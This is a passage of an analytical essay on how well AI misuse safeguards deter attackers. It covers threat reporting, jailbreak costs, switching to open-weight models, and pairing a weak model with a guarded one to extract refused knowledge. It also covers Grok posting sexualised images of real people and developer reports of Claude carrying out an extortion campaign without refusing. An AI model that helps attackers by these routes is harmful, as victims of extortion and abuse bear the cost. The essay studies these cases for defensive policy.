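A Florida case is a clearer success. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI informed the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. Deputies checked on the woman, who had saved many threatening messages he had sent her, and then arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the threat, but the report reached the police in time for them to intervene.

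Both men had a personal target and needed little technical help, so their cases are better evidence about threats of domestic violence than about the patient weapon-builder in the Redwood calculation.

Child sexual abuse material leads to far more reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, though several can concern the same user. This material is illegal in itself, so reviewers don't have to guess what the user will do next. OpenAI also reports that governments made 794 requests for user data in those six months, up from 309 in the previous six. Through these requests, a user's chats can become evidence against him even if the company never flagged them, which adds to the threat of punishment.

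OpenAI also bans accounts it connects to romance scams and state influence operations, as Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported. The company has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to including the numbers of bans or referrals. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had no reliable evidence on whether the risk of suspension or prosecution deterred anyone, and the figures published since don't provide any.

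In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and sought help with planning attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they triggered safeguards on all four services, including account suspensions, but obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. That leaves a human reviewer little time to intervene. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical conclusions, and the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience.

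### False alarms and privacy

Sending many queries makes an attacker more likely to be caught, but it also makes an innocent user more likely to have a query read. If each harmless query independently has a 0.1% chance of being read by an expert, a researcher who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance of having at least one read. That may be acceptable on a specialised biology service whose customers know about the monitoring, but it is harder to accept on a general chatbot, where people discuss their health and marriages.

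False accusations are a problem because very few users plan violence. Suppose a hypothetical service has ten million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its monitors flag 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. The monitors will produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. If human reviewers recognise all 90 planners and clear 99% of the people wrongly flagged, the company will still report about 100 innocent people, more than half of those it reports. With a higher threshold for reporting, the company would protect many of them but miss some planners, a trade-off OpenAI faced in June 2025.

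Large numbers of reports may also overwhelm the police. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that YouTube's head of UK public policy told a public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that police would be "inundated" if the company referred every piece of hate speech it removed. Hate speech is much more common than attack planning, so this is a reason to report selectively, and the police may still be able to handle a few hundred serious cases.

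Police also need enough context to judge a report. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that investigators received only his client's messages and none of ChatGPT's replies. The records in the Florida case also lacked the replies, but there the woman's own evidence supported the accusation. Without such evidence, police may be unable to tell a plan from fiction unless they see both sides of the conversation.

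Critics disagree about who should make these decisions. Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer quoted in The Straits Times, warns against turning AI companies into a private surveillance arm of the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, says companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to report, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic. A law that set the threshold for reporting would meet Eby's objection but might worsen the problem Khoo warns about.

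### New accounts and unmonitored models

The Redwood calculation assumes that one detection ends the project. Without identity checks, an attacker can spread 100 queries over ten accounts. If each query has a 5% chance of being detected, he should expect to lose about four accounts, and he can continue on the others unless the developer links them or the police trace him. A passport check makes this harder, though he could still use someone else's documents or recruit a person with a clean record. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want strict checks for the biology service but accept that a developer may not be able to impose them on everyone who uses its main model. They suggest extending the checks to all those users if the estimated damage from cybercrime passes a set level.

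None of this reaches someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism also warned the Southport inquiry about this, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. The Redwood Research essay concedes that its plan does nothing about the problem, and suggests withholding the weights of models that would make biological weapons much easier to build, at least until defences improve or other steps in building a weapon become hard enough. Until then, an attacker who fears detection has a reason to accept a weaker model that nobody monitors.

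## Turning to other models when one refuses

An attacker who can't get help from one model may get it from another. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar relied on this possibility in 2023 when they called alignment pointless against anyone who could pay to have an open model altered. Whether they were right depends on how capable the other model is and how hard it is to use.

### The cheapest option that is good enough

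Earlier, *a* stood for the cost of an attacker's best alternative to a guarded model. He usually has several alternatives, and only some are good enough for his project. If option *i* costs him *c*ᵢ in time, money and risk, his real cost is

*C* = min *c*ᵢ, taken over the options that are good enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best hosted model takes 40 hours to jailbreak, a less guarded rival takes 5, and an open-weight model takes 10 hours to set up. If any of the three can support the attacker's project, he needs only 5 hours, even if the best model's safeguards become ten times as hard to evade. If the rival's safeguards improve so that it also takes 40 hours to jailbreak, he needs 10, because the open-weight model is now the fastest option. But if only the best hosted model can support his project, he needs 40 hours, or 400 if its safeguards become ten times as hard to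 evade.

Strengthening the safeguards on the best-guarded model therefore matters most for projects that only that model can support, though it also hinders attackers who settle for a less capable one.

When one model refuses, a bad actor's simplest alternative is another hosted service. FAR.AI estimates that getting past a model's safeguards costs from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for the two best-defended models, so switching could save him thousands of dollars. The new provider can still monitor him, fix the weakness he exploits or close his account.

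Running an open-weight model on his own machine removes those risks, and he may not have to strip out its refusals. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

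The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, got a more mixed result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) when the request didn't sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

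Open-weight models are cheap to use. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Those are the developers' advertised prices for hosted use, but someone who wants privacy needs their own hardware, and the largest models won't run on a home computer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The research organisation Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less, according to its *Open-weight models*. A novice who wants complete privacy may therefore be further behind the frontier than the leading open models are.

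An attacker can also combine a weak unguarded model with a strong guarded one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measure what the strong model adds as

Δ = *r*_attack − *r*_weak

where *r*_attack is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with its help and *r*_weak is the share he completes with the weak model alone. They used 50 difficult biology questions on which the weak model did about as well as random guessing. When they asked GPT-5 directly, it answered about 1% correctly because it refused most of them. The two models together got 51%. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice, and answering questions is a long way from making a weapon. But refusals alone evidently don't keep all of a strong model's knowledge from an attacker. Brown and colleagues found that filters judging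 one query at a time did poorly against the combination, while monitoring a user's queries together showed promise.

An attacker can also do without a model's help. Brown and colleagues report that web searches and unguarded open models were enough for most tasks in existing safety tests, so refusing those tasks does little to hinder an attacker. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners did about as well on the core tasks without a model as with one, though this may change as models improve.

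### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually estimate how far open models trail closed ones by giving both the same tests, finding an earlier closed model that did about as well as the best open one, and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months.

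UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyberattacks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack.

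Newer estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives that figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

It is hard to find a trend in these figures, partly because the methods give conflicting results. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with a model released six months earlier on overall ability, and with one released four months earlier on cyber ability. Epoch AI's figures show a longer lag for cyber ability (six to seven months) than for overall ability (four months). The two organisations tested different models at different times, but because they disagree on which ability lags more, a change of two or three months may reflect the choice of tests.

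CAISI's scores show how much that choice matters:

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

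GLM-5.2 was level with the other two on science questions, but its PortBench score was about half that of Mythos Preview. PortBench is private, which makes it harder for developers to train for it. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month lag on public tests could mean nearly eight months on private ones. The same analysis mentions that researchers can also overstate the gap when they test an open model on another company's servers and get worse results than the model can produce.

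A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. Epoch AI compares the average gap of 8 points on its index to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### From test scores to dangerous abilities

An attack can fail because the attacker lacks one necessary ability, even if his model's average score is close to the frontier. In July 2026, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 tasks, the model never built an exploit that let it run code of its choice on the target. The most capable closed models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

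The same researchers also tested Kimi K3 on the simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most successful closed models finished in six and seven of ten. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

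Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 are similarly uneven, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The model scored 84.5% on finding software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 54.4% on building exploits, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. More recently, the testing company Vals tested how well models could break into simulated company networks. DeepSeek's open-weight model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article. In the harder of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27.

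UK AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other fields. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind on biology tasks as well, but that lag may matter less in a laboratory, where novices in the 2025 trial gained little even from the best models. UK AISI also cautions that its figure of four to seven months doesn't predict when open models will match a sudden advance such as Mythos Preview's.

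If open-weight developers learn partly from closed models, safeguards could affect the lag itself. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, which means training on its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. A closed model that refuses to build exploits may give its imitators few examples to learn from. If so, stronger safeguards on one model would also make the alternatives worse, contrary to the simple calculation above. This is still a hypothesis, and it rests on an allegation.

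### What the delay is worth

Critics of safeguards often treat a delay of a few months as negligible. UK AISI replies that strong defences on the most capable models can create an adaptation buffer, which is the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate a capability and when attackers can use it in practice. AISI accepts that the buffer is temporary, because developing a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time and someone will eventually release one without safeguards.

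Let *L* be the length of the buffer, *D* the time defenders need to prepare and *s* the time they waste before starting. The period in which attackers have the capability and the defences aren't ready is

*s* + *D* − *L*, or zero if that is negative

Suppose the preparations take six months and the buffer lasts five. Defenders who start immediately are exposed for one month, compared with six if there were no buffer. If they start three months late, they are exposed for four months instead of nine.

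*L* varies by attacker. A skilled group that can jailbreak the guarded model in a day has almost no wait, while a novice may have to wait for an open model he can run himself. The buffer therefore most delays the people least able to get past safeguards. It also postpones some attacks even if defenders do nothing.

In computer security, defenders would have to use the best models to find flaws, write fixes, and get users to install them before attackers had similar models. Getting users to install fixes takes time, and a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users are protected. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped. Defenders therefore have to both find more flaws and deliver fixes sooner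 after publishing them. In biology, a few months is very little time to develop a vaccine or pass a law on screening DNA orders.

The best evidence that defenders use the time comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave 13 large American companies early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to a social-media post that Mediafax reproduces, a study compared these companies with 267 Chinese technology firms that weren't allowed to use it. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 more per company each month. Their own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to finding 32.

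The gain fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the 13 with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic had also chosen the participants, which may have been improving faster than others anyway. More importantly, the study counted disclosures but didn't measure how quickly users installed the fixes or whether successful attacks became rarer. Z.ai's own list of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects doesn't measure these either.

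Other signs suggest that defenders are struggling to keep up. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. In October 2026 there were so many disclosures of critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to patch the internet. The strain could equally mean that the buffer was too short. The surge in disclosures doesn't show which explanation is right, because disclosures surge both when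 defenders get ahead and when attackers do.

Restricting access can also keep the best tools from defenders. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A technology executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* says Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. A defender without approved access can't start using the best models when the buffer begins, so *s* is larger for that defender.

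No study yet shows that defenders have used the buffer to secure a system that would otherwise have been open to attack. The Glasswing figures make this plausible for large companies with good security teams, but hospitals, small firms and local governments have far less capacity to do it.

### The case for defending targets

If attackers will get the capability anyway, defenders might do better to focus on protecting the targets. Narayanan and Kapoor call for resilience on these grounds. In the notation above, a defence that adds a cost *d* to an attack raises the attacker's total cost to *C* + *d* whichever model he uses, though he may avoid *d* by switching to a less protected target.

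Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, makes a version of this case for open models. According to The Next Web, he told journalists that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. He concludes that developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

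Papadatos's objection is strongest when many targets must each protect themselves. Defending targets works better when one organisation can act for everyone, as when a browser maker updates every copy automatically or a DNA company refuses an order. A contagious disease threatens the whole population, and defences such as vaccines may arrive only after many people are ill.

The two approaches also help each other. A longer delay gives targets more time to prepare, and better-protected targets suffer less damage when the delay ends. The approaches compete only for money and political attention, and much of the money comes from different sources, since developers pay for safeguards while companies mostly pay to protect their own computers.

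### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Safeguards on a hosted model are meant to block access to knowledge the model has. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This works the same way regardless of the user's intent or how many accounts they open, and it stays in place when they download the weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on such text, using up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) and 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models with protections added after their initial training.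 The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

They also found the main weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use the missing information when it appears in the text the model is given, for instance through a search tool. An attacker who can find the right documents can therefore recover some of the lost help, but he has to know what to look for. Filtering probably hinders a novice much more than a trained biologist, which is the opposite of what one would want if skilled groups were the main danger.

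Results from small models may not carry over to large ones either. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had about 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. In a separate experiment Anthropic reported in August 2025, filtering out information about weapons cut a model's margin over random guessing on a test of dangerous knowledge by only a third. UK AISI says the evidence for filtering is early and that it remains unclear how targeted and effective the technique can be.

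Filtering training data should work best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised. Much of the knowledge a model needs to attack software is also needed to write and repair it, so removing that knowledge would make the model worse at ordinary programming. If one open-weight developer filters its data and another releases an equally capable unfiltered model, an attacker will download the unfiltered one.

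### Testing open-weight models before release

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a developer has to find the worst uses of an open-weight model before releasing it. In a useful test, the developer assumes that attackers will remove the model's refusals and train it further for their own purposes.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this version still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier.

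That comparison makes sense for a single release, because an attacker gains little from a model that is no better than one he already has. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify a small improvement on the last model, and after ten releases the total improvement may be large. A fixed limit on dangerous ability would prevent this if all the leading developers kept to it.

Z.ai disclosed much less about GLM-5.2. According to CAISI, the company reported no results for cyber abilities or safeguards, and The Next Web found no published safety framework for the model. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a programme that gave only selected security partners access, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights only after two weeks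 of safety evaluation with such partners. Those two weeks add little to a lag of several months, though they may be enough for partners to fix a few serious flaws.

Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. They found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations, but Moonshot released it anyway. The testers' assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber abilities. CAISI's review of GLM-5.2 wasn't a worst-case test either, because CAISI tested the model with its trained refusals intact.

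## Evidence from casual users and ordinary criminals

Tests of open-weight models show what users could switch to after a refusal, but not how many do. Only evidence from real users can show that, and most of those on record were much less determined than someone building a weapon. Some were ordinary members of a social network, and others were criminals who discussed their work on public forums or lost their accounts when a developer caught them.

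### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking the account to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

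They estimate that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. To get this figure, they ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed about 65% as sexualised images of women, men or children, which implies about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 overall. Sampling error gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

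Nobody has published the share of images that were sexualised before 31 December, so sexualised images may not have risen fourteenfold, as images overall did. But even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised images of women, the number of such images would still have risen almost sixfold.

X first restricted the feature on 8 January, when it limited image creation on the platform to paying users. Futurism (2026), which dates this change to 9 January, points out that subscribers could still undress people in images and that Grok's website went on producing such images for free. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X announced on 14 January that Grok's account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X also promised to block such images of real people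 elsewhere in Grok, but only where they are illegal.

The first step is more relevant to the dispute about motivation, because anyone who paid a modest subscription fee could still make the same images. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly, though they give no figure. The fee may not have been the only deterrent, since a subscription also ties an account to a means of payment, and some users may have stopped because they feared being identified.

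After the second step, the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still let people generate sexual content privately.

### What the Grok figures can establish

A before-and-after comparison is good evidence when the outcome changes immediately and nothing else changes with it. The account's refusal to produce bikini images meets these conditions fairly well, since it followed directly from the new rule. It's much harder to say how many people gave up, because requests could have fallen without a restriction. Governments had opened investigations, women were publicly objecting, and a fashion that had spread in days might have faded just as quickly anyway.

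The comparison also doesn't show how many people stopped and how many moved to the app or the website, where outsiders can't count the images. Figures for private use over the same weeks would help, because a rise matching the fall in public use would suggest that people moved, while level use would suggest that most gave up. Moving would still have reduced one part of the harm, because Grok had been posting the images in public, sometimes where the woman pictured would see them.

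Conger and colleagues mention no loosening of Grok's rules on 31 December that would explain the surge before the restrictions. Instead, millions of people learned that they could make these images with one sentence, on a site they already used. Tools for making such images had existed for years. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, depicting 3,800 people. Videos take more work than still images, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the forum's users had gone looking for it, while most of Grok's users apparently hadn't sought out a way to make such images.

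The price of the older services may explain why. A 2023 advertisement on one of the crime forums discussed below offered fake nude images at $1 each, or 90 for $75. At the bulk rate, 1.8 million images would have cost $1.5 million. It is unlikely that Grok's users would have paid that much, or that most of them would have approached a stranger on a crime forum.

In the notation from the counterclaim about the margin, the share of people who carry on, *s*(*c*), seems to fall steeply as the effort *c* first rises above zero. The harm per person was small compared with a massacre, but so many people were involved that the total harm was enormous.

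None of this evidence applies directly to requests for written help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A user who requests an image has the finished product within seconds, but written instructions are only the start of a project that may take months. Someone prepared to work that long is unlikely to stop because of a subscription fee. The closest equivalent in text is abuse that needs no further work, such as the teenager's bullying messages in the essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar.

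### How cybercriminals use models

Researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre have collected more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels where people discuss cybercrime. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched this collection for terms related to AI and found 97,895 matching threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

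The study counts threads, not people, so it can't show what share of forum members use a model. Interest was lively but not overwhelming. Software that grouped the threads by subject never found more than 100 a month on the AI topics it identified. This is probably an undercount, because the software assigned no subject to 44% of the threads on boards devoted to AI. A separate classifier put fewer than 3% of the 97,895 threads under AI-assisted coding, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant.

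Forum members who used models for programming mostly wanted ordinary help, such as with an error message or a short script. Many of their success stories came from legitimate jobs and hobbies. Experienced members said that a user needs to know enough to spot the model's mistakes. Beginners got little from the models that they couldn't get more easily from ready-made attack scripts, which are sold on the forums or, once they no longer work well, given away.

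Refusals did have an effect. Until about the end of 2024, members often reported success with jailbreaks. After that, Hughes and colleagues found widespread frustration, and working jailbreaks became harder to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many members said that DeepSeek's models refused less than American ones, and discussion shifted towards open-weight models, where jailbreaks keep working. But members found open-weight models slower and less useful, and running them took hardware that many didn't have.

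This is the displacement that critics of safeguards predict, but the people who moved were worse off for it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to hinder beginners and keep criminals from building large operations on top of the models, but that they "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers". The forum data support the first claim much better than the second, because the study describes few people determined enough to test the second.

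A rival explanation for the lack of AI-enabled crime on the forums is that criminals didn't need the models. Most cybercrime already relies on automation and rented services, and a lack of technical skill rarely limits it. The activities where AI did catch on were romance scams, social media bots, cheap e-books and mass-produced websites that earn advertising money. Safeguards hardly affect much of this work, because a model has little reason to refuse to write a blog post or an affectionate message.

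### Paying for an unrestricted model

Criminals can pay someone else to get around a model's refusals. From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots that they claimed would answer anything, and often said had been specially trained on criminal material. There was demand for these services, but many of the posts Hughes and colleagues found were requests for free access, and reviews tended to be poor. The researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had used the services successfully, either to learn or to produce working tools.

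People who claimed to have built one well-known service left the market and admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot that anyone could have matched with public tools. Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that traced 212 such services to eight underlying systems, so buyers had far less choice than the advertisements suggested.

Later accounts describe a similar market. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports on another study of underground forums, which found that many services just resold mainstream models with a jailbreak. Customers complained about quality, and some worried that the seller was recording what they typed. According to SecurityBrief UK, the security company Trend Micro found that many advertised "uncensored" tools vanished quickly, and that those that survived mostly focused on bypassing commercial models' restrictions.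 Sophos, another security company, found sellers offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to buyers who then had to ask one another how to set it up.

Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold what it said was discounted access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Criminals have no consumer protection, so one drawback of going elsewhere is the risk of being robbed.

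Services that never refuse were neither popular nor effective, but this is only weak evidence that refusals were not the main thing holding beginners back, because the services offered poor models. One ran on a model with six billion parameters, far less capable than the hosted models of the time. The forums therefore show that beginners gained little from a poor model without safeguards, but provide almost no evidence about what they would do with an excellent one. This gap in the evidence matters more as open-weight models come closer to the frontier.

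People with more skill can avoid buying these services. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found experienced members explaining how to run unrestricted open models privately, for readers who wanted an alternative to the paid services. Such instructions make misuse easier for everyone who can follow them, much as a published jailbreak does.

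The Cambridge data end in December 2025, and the market has matured since. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026), by the security company Rapid7, still describes criminals using AI mainly to speed up routine tasks, not to run autonomous attacks. Security companies have an incentive to exaggerate threats, which makes this fairly restrained assessment more credible.

### Criminals caught by developers

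Developers' own reports describe much more capable offenders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

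Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal move through the victims' networks, sorted the stolen files, suggested how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and the report doesn't mention Claude refusing at any point. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a detector for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. It reports no arrest and doesn't say whether any victim paid.

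The operator's level of skill is less clear. Anthropic presents the case as one person achieving what used to take a team. But the operator worked on a system designed for security testing and gave Claude written instructions about preferred methods of attack, which a complete beginner could hardly have done. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the same report, describes a better example of a low-skilled offender, someone with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

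Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Leaving aside state-backed groups, its most serious criminal cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a loose collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, a single stolen credential led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

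A lone French-speaking activist also used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for looking up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement. The aim was to expose opponents and apparently not to make money, so raising the cost of the work might have deterred the activist less than it would a business.

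The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. An API key lets a program use a model, with the use billed to the key's owner. Some ShinyHunters affiliates also used stolen keys, which they found in their victims' systems. The thief gets free computing power, and any suspicion falls first on the legitimate customer. Identity checks don't help much because the thief isn't the person who passed them, so the developer has to recognise the misuse from the activity itself.

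As in 2025, the criminal cases ended with bans, and Anthropic describes no refusal that stopped any of these offenders. One extortionist, however, failed to get access in the first place. This Russian speaker, who had previously attacked hotel-booking companies, targeted about thirty AI companies in four days. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but more than a dozen routes failed. The extortionist was skilled and persistent and already had other models, which suggests that the alternatives weren't good enough for everybody. The case also suggests that tight access restrictions can withstand at least some motivated attackers.

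Anthropic also says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and that their safeguards greatly reduce the harmful cyber tasks the models can perform. This is consistent with FAR.AI's tests, in which Fable 5 resisted every attack. But Fable 5's system card dates from June 2026, so criminals had at most about three of the nine months to use it. They may also have found Anthropic's older models good enough, or have misused the new ones without anyone noticing.

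In its largest set of cases, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous offenders now stand out for how well they coordinate AI tools through an operation rather than for technical skill. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to write malware. This figure doesn't measure how much of the malware worked or how many people Claude turned away.

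### What profit implies about persistence

Ordinary criminals, unlike terrorists, need to make a profit, which roughly limits what they will spend to get past a safeguard. Hughes and colleagues describe many small schemes that earn a few hundred dollars a week. FAR.AI puts the minimum cost of finding a jailbreak on the best-defended models at $14,000, which is about 47 weeks' income for someone making $300 a week. A single ransom of $75,000 would cover that cost more than five times.

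Added effort and expense should therefore discourage low-end criminals long before they affect extortionists. But many low-end schemes need nothing a model would refuse, while extortionists, who do need such help, have the resources to keep trying. Safeguards probably have the most effect on the criminals in between, who would like to attempt something more ambitious but don't expect it to earn enough to justify weeks of failed attempts. These criminals are also the least visible in any record, because they appear neither in ransom cases nor among the successful blog farmers.

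This limit is weaker when many buyers share the cost of a jailbreak. A seller who spends $14,000 on one can recover the money by charging 200 customers $70 each. But most jailbreaks on the forums don't last long, so the business is risky, which may help explain why so many of the services disappeared.

### Offenders who make child abuse imagery

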